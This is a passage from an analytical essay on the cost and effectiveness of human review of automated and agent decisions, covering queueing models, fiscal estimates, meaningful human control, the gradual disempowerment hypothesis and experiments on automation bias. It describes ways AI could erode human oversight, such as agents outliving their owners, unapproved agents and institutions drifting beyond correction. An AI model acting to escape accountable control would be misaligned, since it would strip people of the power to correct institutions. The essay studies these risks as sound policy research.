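decisions × request rate × hours per review ÷ hours each reviewer works in a year,

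where the request rate is the share of decisions for which someone asks for a human. At a request rate of 1 percent, 100,000 reviews take 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 31 people at 1,600 hours each. Few institutions of that size would struggle to pay 31 salaries. At 20 percent the institution needs 625 reviewers, and if it also makes ten times as many decisions, it needs 6,250.

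AI agents can increase both the number of decisions and the rate at which people appeal them, since they can make appealing almost effortless. For example, a benefits office whose staff check each claim once a year might have an agent check every claim monthly, making twelve times as many decisions about the same people.

### The price of a review

If a system makes 10 million decisions at $0.02 each, and 1 percent of them go to human review at $20 each, the decisions cost $200,000 and the reviews cost $2 million, ten times as much. This ratio is a poor guide to what an institution can afford, because it rises whenever machine decisions get cheaper. If the price of a machine decision fell by 90 percent, the reviews would cost a hundred times as much as the decisions, but the bill for reviewers would still be $2 million.

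Twenty dollars is probably too low an estimate for one human review. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 7* (2025), considered a bill to give workers a human reviewer for automated disciplinary decisions and estimated the salary and benefits of each extra state employee at about $150,000 a year. Over 1,600 hours, that is about $94 an hour, or $47 for a half-hour review. Independent review costs much more. ADR Center's *Service Fees* lists one dispute body's charges to social media platforms when users challenge their decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act: €500 for a basic case of up to two hours' work, and up to €1,500 for a complex one. Users pay nothing. At €500 each, 100,000 reviews would cost €50 million, though that price covers a formal decision from an outside body, and many appeals need less.

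In addition to the cases people ask to have reviewed, an institution may send reviewers the cases its AI is unsure about. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the low-confidence verdicts went to a human. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to reach 76 percent accuracy, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and the other only 29.6 percent. These review rates depend on an assumed success rate for the human reviewers.

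The illustrative institution would need 1,225 reviewers at the first share and 925 at the second. An agent that can identify which of its decisions are likely to be wrong could therefore save 300 salaries without being any more accurate, and a buyer who compared only accuracy scores would miss that saving.

### Official estimates

Published budgets for human-review rights are small, mainly because they leave out the cost of reviewers. Colorado's SB 26-189 provides for "meaningful human review" of adverse automated decisions in areas including jobs, housing and public benefits. The official estimate of its effect on the state budget, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), is $56,286, which pays for a lawyer to work two-fifths time for one year writing the rules. The staff assumed that state agencies could start with their existing money and ask for more later.

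The state's Judicial Department had been more concerned about an earlier AI law. It estimated that it would need $673,957 and 7.6 posts in the first year, mostly in probation services and partly because people could appeal, according to a 2024 fiscal note for the Colorado General Assembly. The note did not accept the estimate, on the grounds that the law covered fewer computer systems than the department had assumed.

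California's first estimate similarly leaves out the cost of having people decide cases. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected its proposed rules on automated decisions to cost each business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year, based on 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time at $91.14 an hour. A developer can build the opt-out form, but someone then has to decide the cases of the people who fill it in. The final estimate, in the agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), is $4.8 billion over ten years, but it also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so it doesn't isolate the cost of review.

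StateScoop's *California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes a larger estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for state and local agencies under a bill called AB 1018. That total includes audits, training and legal enforcement as well as appeals. Lawmakers have since narrowed the bill substantially, according to the business group OCBC (2026).

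These estimates lack a request rate. The committee that examined SB 7 said the cost would depend on the number of appeals, which it did not know, so it offered an illustration of ten agencies hiring two people each, for $3 million a year. In the model above, raising the request rate from 0.1 percent to 20 percent increases the number of reviewers needed from three to 625.

### How queues form

Having enough reviewers on average does not keep waits short, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to answer is

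*W* = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

If a small office can close ten cases a day and receives five requests on an average day, people wait an average of a fifth of a day for a decision. The average wait rises to one day at nine requests, two days at 9.5, and ten days at 9.9. A 10 percent increase in requests, from 9 to 9.9 a day, therefore makes the wait ten times longer.

Large offices cope better with random peaks. One that can close 1,000 cases a day and receives 990 has the same 1 percent of slack, but its average wait is only a tenth of a day. A large office still can't keep up with a lasting shortfall. If 1,100 requests arrive every day, the backlog grows by 100 a day and the formula no longer applies, because the wait grows without limit.

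*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that avoiding this requires the number of decisions multiplied by the share sent to people to stay below the number of reviewers multiplied by their speed. The 31 reviewers above narrowly miss this condition, since they can close 99,200 cases a year and 100,000 arrive. The paper also describes a way to meet it without hiring anyone. Its software passes a case to a person when it cannot narrow the possibilities to one answer. When the reviewers are at capacity, the software tolerates a higher error rate, which sends fewer cases to people but leads to more mistakes in the cases it decides alone.

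Long queues also affect the quality of review. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers who check an AI's draft only if the risk of an error exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of a reviewer's time and falls with the harm from a missed error and the effectiveness of checking. In a congested office, every minute spent on one case delays all the others, so time becomes more valuable and the threshold rises. In one of their examples, a shift towards riskier drafts raises it from about 11 percent to 33 percent. A reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30 percent chance of error without checking it. This result comes from a mathematical model rather than observation of real offices, but it suggests that careful staff could end up doing token review just by trying to keep waits down.

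The appeals system of Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, shows how long a queue for review can get, although AI did not cause this one. Federal law allows 90 days for an appeal, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026), but by November 2017 the average had reached 1,217 days. The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals planned to expand from 92 judges' teams to as many as 198. A court then set yearly targets for reducing the backlog. By mid-2019 the office had cut it by 25 percent, to 318,254 appeals, according to the American Hospital Association, one of the plaintiffs.

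Hiring more staff worked for Medicare, but it may not work where demand keeps compounding. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if the load on reviewers grows at a compound rate while capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, the load must eventually exceed capacity. Suppose an institution starts with 62 reviewers, twice as many as it needs, and hires 31 more every year while requests double annually. Requests overtake its capacity after two years. Starting with 124 reviewers would postpone this by only nine months, whereas slowing the growth so that requests double every two years would postpone it by four years. Requests would level off once everyone who wants a human reviewer has asked for one, unless the number of decisions kept growing.

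### Why opt-out channels shrink

Letting people opt out of an automated service means running a second service staffed by humans. Most of the cost of that second service, including premises, phone lines and trained staff, stays the same however many people use it. If the fixed cost is $2 million a year, it comes to $10 a user when 200,000 people choose the human service and $400 a user when only 5,000 do.

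Cash has the same problem. Banks have to keep machines stocked and vans running even when most customers pay by card, so each remaining withdrawal costs more to provide. Paper forms are similar, because an office needs somebody to open the post and type in the answers whether ten forms arrive or a thousand.

A rising cost per user can lead to cuts that raise it further. A manager who compares $400 per user with two cents for a machine decision might shorten the opening hours. People who can manage the automated service then switch to it, which raises the cost per user again and strengthens the case for closing the human channel. Those who remain are likely to have the fewest alternatives, like the Colorado benefit applicants without smartphones.

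The $400 figure is misleading, though, because the channel still costs $2 million in total, as it did when it was popular. Spread over all 10 million decisions, that is 20 cents each. Whether to count the cost per user or per decision depends on what the channel is for. If it serves a private preference, like a wish for a nicer room, it seems fair to charge the people who want it. If it is a form of insurance, everyone should contribute, including people who will need a human only when the automated service locks them out.

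To serve as a backup, however, the human review channel needs enough staff to help when the automated system fails. Five thousand half-hour cases take 2,500 hours, which is less than two people work in a year. A team of two cannot cover its own holidays and illnesses, let alone replace a system that makes 10 million decisions. An organization can therefore keep offering an opt-out after it no longer has enough reviewers to take over from a failed system.

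Spare staff are difficult to defend because an office that keeps enough people for the next surge will look overstaffed in every year without one. Medicare's hearings office had too many people after its years of backlog, and a whistleblower complaint substantiated by the US Office of Special Counsel put the waste at $30 million over 2023 and 2024. Some of that money may really have been waste. The office has since laid off 185 employees, RealClearInvestigations reported.

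### When review reduces errors

Spending money on review also makes more sense if the reviewers improve the decisions. Rearranged, the earlier condition for this is

*p* > *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*).

Human review that corrects 60 percent of wrong decisions but wrongly changes 5 percent of correct ones adds as many errors as it removes when 7.7 percent of the reviewed decisions are wrong. At lower error rates, it adds more errors than it removes because there are so many correct decisions to change.

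Appealed decisions are likely to be wrong more often than average, because the people affected often have information the machine lacked, and because the effort of appealing discourages people who suspect the refusal was right. Suppose a machine refuses 100,000 people, 2 percent of them wrongly, and 30 percent of the wrongly refused appeal but only 3 percent of the others do. Reviewers would then receive 3,540 appeals, about 17 percent of them from people who were wrongly refused.

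| | Review of every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 100,000 | 3,540 |
| Wrong refusals among them | 2,000 (2%) | 600 (17%) |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 1,200 | 360 |
| Correct refusals spoiled | 4,900 | 147 |
| Change in total errors | 3,700 more | 213 fewer |
| Reviewers needed | 31 | 1 |

Review on request is more accurate here and costs less than reviewing every case, but it misses the 1,400 wrongly refused people who never appeal. Reviewing every case would reach them, though this reviewer would also overturn four correct refusals for each wrong one corrected.

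Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews social media platforms' decisions for users in the EU, disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Platforms are unlikely to get most of their moderation decisions wrong, so users probably brought the centre an unusually error-prone selection. This evidence is indirect, and the centre could examine the content in fewer than 3,000 of its more than 10,200 decisions.

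The advantage of appeals has limits. In the example, wrongly refused people are ten times as likely to appeal as others, but once the machine gets fewer than about 0.8 percent of its refusals wrong, errors make up less than 7.7 percent of appeals and the same reviewer starts to do harm. Chatrath and colleagues add that cases selected for human review may be harder than average, so a reviewer who performs well on a random sample could correct fewer errors and spoil more correct decisions among real appeals.

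Treating all errors as equally harmful also biases the calculation against review. If wrongly refusing someone housing support does five times as much harm as wrongly granting it, the break-even point falls from 7.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

### How an institution can respond

An institution that receives more requests than it can review may hire more staff, as Medicare did, or find ways to review less.

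Charging a fee for human review deters agents that would otherwise file thousands of appeals. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes attaching a cost to each submission beyond the ordinary limits, tied to the submitter's identity, so that nobody could get submissions through in bulk. Charging money burdens people unequally, however, since a $20 fee is trivial to some and a day's food to others.

Restricting who may appeal has a similar effect. A Medicare dispute must involve at least $200 to reach a judge in 2026, up from $190 the year before, according to PolicyRisk's *Medicare Ups Stakes* (2025). In the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Judicial Dispute Threshold Increases in 2026*, a representative of independent practices complains that "most of us won't meet the thresholds". Such limits reserve judges for larger disputes, but a machine could then make the same $150 mistake thousands of times without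 any single case reaching a judge.

Delay shortens the queue without any announcement, because people find other jobs, borrow money or give up while they wait. The Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which may be tolerable for a deleted photograph but not for a suspended account that someone needs for work.

Token review costs even less, because if reviewers spend three minutes on a case instead of thirty, the original 31 people can handle a request rate of 10 percent. The institution can report short waits and a human decision in every case, so its published figures may even improve.

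A company can also concede an appeal. ADR Center charges a platform €250 instead of €500 if the platform reverses its decision before the centre rules. A company that pays $20 per review saves money by granting every appeal over a $15 charge. This works when only the company's money is at stake. It would be a bad way to settle an appeal over a threatening post, because the person threatened would suffer the consequences.

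An institution that claims it cannot afford proper review should first disclose how much it saved by automating. Having people make all 10 million decisions at $20 each would have cost $200 million. Automating them and having people review 20 percent costs about $40 million, which saves 80 percent. Fines can strengthen the incentive to spend some of that saving on reviewers. At ADR Center's basic price, Uber's €824,990,000 fine would pay for about 1.65 million independent reviews.

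But the savings do not grow with the number of decisions. The old budget of $200 million buys 10 million reviews. That covers every decision if the institution makes 10 million, 10 percent if it makes 100 million, and 1 percent if it makes a billion. Many of the additional decisions would be too minor for anyone to contest, which helps, but no human budget ever existed for them. The money also may not reach the bodies that need it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing agents effectively requires expertise and investment that governments are struggling to provide.

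The other possible source of relief is AI that shortens each review, though time spent correcting missed errors also counts. Suppose an AI summary cuts a review from 30 minutes to ten, but the reviewer sometimes misses an error that later takes two hours to fix. The summary saves time overall only if this happens in fewer than one in six cases.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that people can wait longer even when the average time spent on each case falls. In their example, handling a case by hand takes an hour. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15 percent of cases come back and need, on average, more than two hours of further work. The average falls to 51 minutes per case, but the occasional long case delays everyone behind it. People wait longer with the AI than without it unless the office would be busy more than about 76 percent of the time handling cases by hand.

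The AI does help a very busy office, within limits. With the same 15 percent saving, an office whose workload is 10 percent above its capacity could stop its backlog from growing by sending at least 61 percent of its cases through the AI. An office 20 percent above capacity would still fall behind even if it sent every case through the AI.

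## Meaningful human control and gradual disempowerment

An institution that cannot pay for a careful review of every contested case may still be under human control, depending on what control requires. The most developed account of what it requires comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons would fail to tell civilians from combatants and that nobody would be responsible for the deaths. Some also thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies. The campaign group Article 36 condensed these concerns into a demand for "meaningful human control", and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

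The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before anyone had worked out what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They thought having a person "in the loop" was not enough, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no real say in the attack. Even an operator who can change the outcome may lack control if they misunderstand the system or cannot react in time.

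Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone hurt in the street but cannot leave his house has a good reason to help, but his behaviour does not respond to it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two requirements into conditions for systems made up of people and machines, and called them tracking and tracing.

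### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This means the system would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Giving correct answers is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

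The relevant people can be designers, managers or legislators as well as the system's operators, so a driverless car should follow the traffic laws even if its passenger takes them less seriously. The definition doesn't specify whose reasons should count, which is a moral question. It also allows for meaningful control that serves bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable for that reason.

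Tracing requires that a system's acts lead back to at least one person who both understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold him or her to account for what it does. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, and nobody is in a good position to prevent an accident.

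Neither condition requires a human decision in each case. A commander may control a weapon by choosing where to use it, and a city may control driverless cars by giving them separate lanes away from cyclists. An institution could therefore meet both conditions without offering anyone a right to human review. It could also grant every request for human review and still meet neither condition.

### How a formally valid review can fail

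The benefits agent described earlier set a ten-day deadline, treated a blurred photograph of a payslip as no reply, marked the claimant as uncooperative and stopped her payment. When she appeals, a trained reviewer with full authority opens the file, sees that the deadline passed with no document on record, and upholds the decision. Formally, she has put her case to a human who could have changed the outcome.

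We apply the tracking test by changing one of the reasons and checking whether the result changes. If the photograph had been clear enough to show her income, or if she had spent those ten days in hospital, a reviewer whose screen showed only "no document received" would still have given the same answer. The office needs a payslip to establish her income, but the review responded only to the agent's record of what it had received. An attentive and fair-minded reviewer could still fail this test.

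Agents also create failures that no single case reveals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between proximal reasons, which bear closely on one action, and distal reasons, the plans, values and duties behind it. In its example, an agent manages correspondence for the head of a research group and has a sound proximal reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern if she saw it. If a student appealed against one refusal, the review would confirm that the slot had been full but would not reveal the pattern.

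Tracing can fail even when the reviewer gets the right answer. Suppose the reviewer phones the benefit claimant, finds the photograph and restores her payment. The claimant then asks why the agent treated a blurred photograph as no reply. The software supplier knows how the model handles images but has never thought about benefits law, and assumes the office tested the agent on real claims. The manager who deployed the agent accepts responsibility for the claims but believes it reads photographs as well as a clerk does. Nobody can answer for the original decision, even though the reviewer can explain the reversal.

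Better records would help identify the people who should be held accountable. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends recording who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and what happened. It compares delegation to an agent with a power of attorney, which is written, names the person who receives it, sets limits, and can be revoked. It finds none of these four features in the control that people hand to agents today. That seems too sweeping, since an office that writes down an agent's task and restricts its access to files has set at least some limits. But the paper also cites a survey in which 82 percent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. The figure is rough, because the survey was for a company that sells control tools, but an unapproved agent is a clear case in which tracing responsibility to a person is likely to fail.

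### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Meaningful human control concerns a particular system and the people around it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society as a whole even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their hypothesis does not assume a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a machine that seeks power.

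The argument starts with why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less need to tax their citizens and, Kulveit and colleagues argue, less reason to listen to them.

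AI could remove this need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones, but AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that do not, so managers would have good reasons to delegate even if none of them wanted to disempower anybody.

As people become less necessary, institutions can drift away from what people want. In the economy, workers who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers over what companies produce. In culture, harmful ideas have always needed human followers, and a movement that destroyed its own community tended to disappear with it. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another. The state could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and its automated police would not refuse an order to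 fire on a crowd. AI would also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can do harm as easily as it can correct them. Governments may restrain companies, and public opinion may restrain governments, but the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on payments from a government that no longer needed them.

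People might remain well off but have little say in where society is going, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure even basic necessities. They could keep their formal authority in both cases, even if they had permanently lost their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful test of permanence, which is that people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it.

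The early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument have better support than the later ones. Historical research links more responsive government to the state's need for taxes and soldiers. But no society has ever done without its people's work, so claims about what would happen if one did are extrapolations. Oil states are the closest comparison, but they do not all fit the argument. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil.

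Later papers have mostly described the mechanism in more detail without testing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) concentrates on institutions that treat human deliberation as a costly bottleneck. As these institutions delegate more, people lose the ability to do the work, and eventually nobody can contest the machines' decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic version as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a reason markets might not correct the drift. Each handover to an agent can look reasonable and well controlled, and companies barely consider losses such as dignity at work when they assess their risks.

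### What review rights could do at each step

Human-review rights preserve only a small need for human work. At half an hour each, the 10 million decisions in the earlier cost model would occupy 3,125 caseworkers. If agents make the decisions and 1 percent go to review, about 31 reviewers are enough. A strike by these reviewers would only delay appeals, not stop the service as a strike by 3,125 caseworkers would. The reviewers could still refuse to uphold a cruel decision or tell a journalist about it, but they would not see the cases that nobody appeals. Excluding machines from a type of decision would preserve far more of the staff's leverage, but it would cost much more.

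In the economy, the rights apply to decisions about particular people, such as a driver's suspension or a refused loan. They do not cover a company's choice of what to produce or whether to employ people at all. A worker can use them to contest an automated dismissal, but nobody can use them to contest a company's decision not to advertise a job.

The right to human review gives people even less control over culture. A user can appeal when a platform deletes her post. But if the platform's software shows a rumour to a million people because it holds their attention, there may be no decision about any individual to contest.

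Review rights are most useful in dealings with the state, which makes many decisions about named individuals, such as those on benefits, taxes, immigration and bail. Each appeal requires an official to consider how an AI's decision has affected someone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run administration may become too complex for people to review, or that reviewing it may require still more AI. An early version of this problem arises when a reviewer reads an AI's summary and then signs an AI's draft.

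When economic and political power reinforce each other, the rights to human review can be weakened. Legislatures enacted these rights, and companies that would save money without reviewers can lobby to narrow them. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, but they expect such limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value people forgo by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and countries without the rule may grow faster than countries with it. A stopgap could still be well worth having if it kept people able to intervene while they worked on a better solution.

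### Individual redress and collective control

A right to human review directly provides only individual redress, meaning that a person can get a wrong decision corrected. It does not directly provide collective control over an institution, meaning that people can together change the rules and goals by which it decides.

Suppose the benefits agent mishandles blurred photographs and wrongly stops 10,000 people's payments each year. Three percent of them appeal, and reviewers restore all 300 payments. Every appellant is satisfied, but the other 9,700 people have lost their benefits, and the same thing will happen next year. If somebody instead reads the 300 appeals together, notices that blurred photographs are the common cause, changes the rule and reopens the old cases, the same appeals help all 10,000 people. Even 30 appeals might have been enough to reveal the fault. A right that few people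 use can improve the whole system if someone uses the results to correct the rules.

Baum and colleagues propose a form of oversight that includes this feedback. The person responsible for an agent writes down, before it starts work, its purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. Afterwards, that person reviews the agent's actions together, looking for patterns, and revises the instructions. The benefits office might add that the agent must call a person whenever it cannot read a document that a claimant has sent in reply. Such a review could also reveal that the research group's agent was turning away students.

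This is a philosophical proposal, and it works only if the organisation wants to find its mistakes. An organisation that profits from wrongful refusals could study the same appeals to learn which claimants contest refusals, concede those cases and leave the rule unchanged. Baum and colleagues want the people affected to contribute to the inspection and the instructions to be open to challenge, but the organisation still decides whether to revise them.

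Appeals are also usually decided under the existing rule. A claimant who proves that she sent her payslip within ten days will win, but one who argues that ten days is too short for anybody will probably lose, since the reviewer has no power to change the deadline. Changing it takes a legislature, a regulator, a union, or a court that can hear many cases together. For example, a class action led Michigan to promise human involvement in every fraud determination.

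The Uber case shows how individual complaints can contribute to collective control. Each of the 171 drivers had a grievance about their own account. An association with the resources to pursue these grievances submitted the drivers' complaints, and a regulator then acted against the company's whole practice. If Uber's own staff had restored each account on request, the drivers would have been back at work sooner, but the regulator might never have heard about the problem.

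### Slow organisations, owners and resistance

Institutions may not hand over their work as soon as AI can do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued for treating AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also think that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

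The pace of delegation matters a great deal because correction is slow. The Dutch authority fined Uber eight years after the earliest suspensions in the case. Courts and legislatures will have many chances to respond if agents take twenty years to spread through public administration, but there may be hardly any if they take two. A slower spread could still end in disempowerment, since the argument holds that competition rewards whichever organisations change fastest and does not depend on a particular date. The unapproved agents in the vendor's survey also suggest that staff can start delegating before their organisation has decided anything.

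People might also stay in charge through ownership and law, without reviewing individual cases. Shareholders can dismiss a board without reading a single file, and a legislature can extend a deadline from ten days to thirty with one amendment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that the law currently traces harm to a principal, someone with legal duties whom the victim can pursue. This is difficult if an agent has no accountable principal, for example because it has outlived its owner or because somebody set it up to act on its own behalf. Legislators could require every agent to have an accountable principal.

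Kulveit and colleagues dispute the idea that ownership is enough, citing Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows only that one group of human owners can lose out to another. A better objection is that owners and legislators have to act on what others tell them. If agents run the company, write its reports and draft the laws that govern it, the owners may keep every formal power but not know what to change. Ownership also gives control only to shareholders, so it doesn't help a benefit claimant who has no shares.

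Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that institutions will ever run without people. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes large AI models as a way of reorganising relationships among people, as markets and bureaucracies are, and rejects the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, AI may still leave many people with less power, but other people will have gained it, and voters and courts would be opposing powerful people, as they have before.

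Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct critique of the hypothesis in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where he considers it technologically deterministic. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. He thinks that people who lose jobs or autonomy will organise, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they struck for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their laws and institutions differ, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

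Jedlička is right that the original paper contains little discussion of conflict. It mostly assumes that automated surveillance and policing would contain a revolt. But his examples are less reassuring than they look. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because they still needed writers, and AI is supposed to remove that kind of leverage. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while institutions still depend on the people who resist.

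### What would count for and against the hypothesis

Rapid growth and rising incomes would not settle the matter, since both are compatible with relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would measure how far AI had replaced people, but not whether people could still correct the institutions that had replaced them, which is what proponents and critics of the hypothesis disagree about. The following observations would be more informative.

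| What to observe | Evidence for the hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to take work back from agents | Institutions keep the agents despite public objections, because nobody else can do the work | Institutions return the work to people and carry on |
| Rules that produce many successful appeals | The rules stay in force | Institutions change them and reopen old cases |
| Governments that need fewer workers and taxpayers | They respond less to voters | They respond as much as before |
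| Organisations that keep people in charge | They lose ground and give up the practice | They keep up, or competitors copy them |
| Laws on AI as the industry grows richer | Lobbying weakens them | Legislatures maintain or strengthen them |

Flint's decision to stop using its pipe-finding tool is a small piece of evidence against the hypothesis. Residents objected to the tool even though it outperformed people, and the city gave the work back to people. But Flint still had staff who could do the job, though less well than the tool, and an institution that had relied on agents for twenty years might have no such staff.

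The largest body of data so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead users to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case, in which the user risked losing touch with reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of users giving ratings may have changed.

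None of this measures whether institutions are drifting, and people asking for help with a romantic message are in a very different position from people contesting a benefit decision. The study is still relevant to Jedlička's expectation that people will resist, because users gave the potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Complaints may therefore be a poor early warning.

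## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

In the cost model, the reviewer corrected 60 percent of wrong decisions and overturned 5 percent of correct ones, but those figures were only illustrative. Experiments can measure such rates because the researchers know the right answer in every case and can make the machine give wrong answers on purpose. Most of the results are discouraging for human review, but a very large trial in cancer screening went well.

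### The evidence up to 2022

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared what governments ask of human overseers in 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents with how people had performed in studies. Twenty of the documents restricted "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does, fourteen emphasized the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 relied on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green concluded that the great majority of the research suggested they cannot.

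Some of that research concerned automation bias, which can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). But Green also found people rejecting good advice. American judges often overrode a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

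The problem is more that people overrule machines in the wrong cases than that they trust them too much or too little. If a machine gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer who shows independence by reversing ten of them at random will, on average, spoil 9.5 correct decisions and fix only 0.5 wrong ones.

Two sets of experiments by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen support this reading. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score were 36.4 percent more likely to go above it, and 21.5 percent less likely to go below it, when the defendant was black. The second set, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), added decisions about loans. Green later summarised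 the results as showing that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people who depart from the advice are usually wrong to do so.

These participants were members of the public, who might be worse than professionals at spotting a bad score. Green does cite one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate.

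The best-known experiment from this period tested doctors. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose pictures of skin lesions. Each participant gave a diagnosis alone and could then change it after seeing an AI's assessment of the picture. When the AI showed a probability for each of seven possible diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent.

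The researchers then switched the AI's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis wherever it had favoured the correct one. For the 155 people who took this part of the test, a median gain of 9.5 percent from using the AI became a median loss of 6.3 percent. Participants at every level of experience, including the experts, did worse.

Participants had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, so the loss came from people giving up correct diagnoses. This is a problem for the safeguard of having reviewers form a view before they open the AI's analysis. The safeguard probably still helps, since participants who were confident in their first diagnosis, as inferred from how quickly they answered, changed it only 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who were not. But it will help least in difficult cases, where reviewers are less sure of their first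 view.

### When people and machines do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, because a single experiment might reflect an unusual task or a badly designed screen. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the combination did better than whatever it is compared with.

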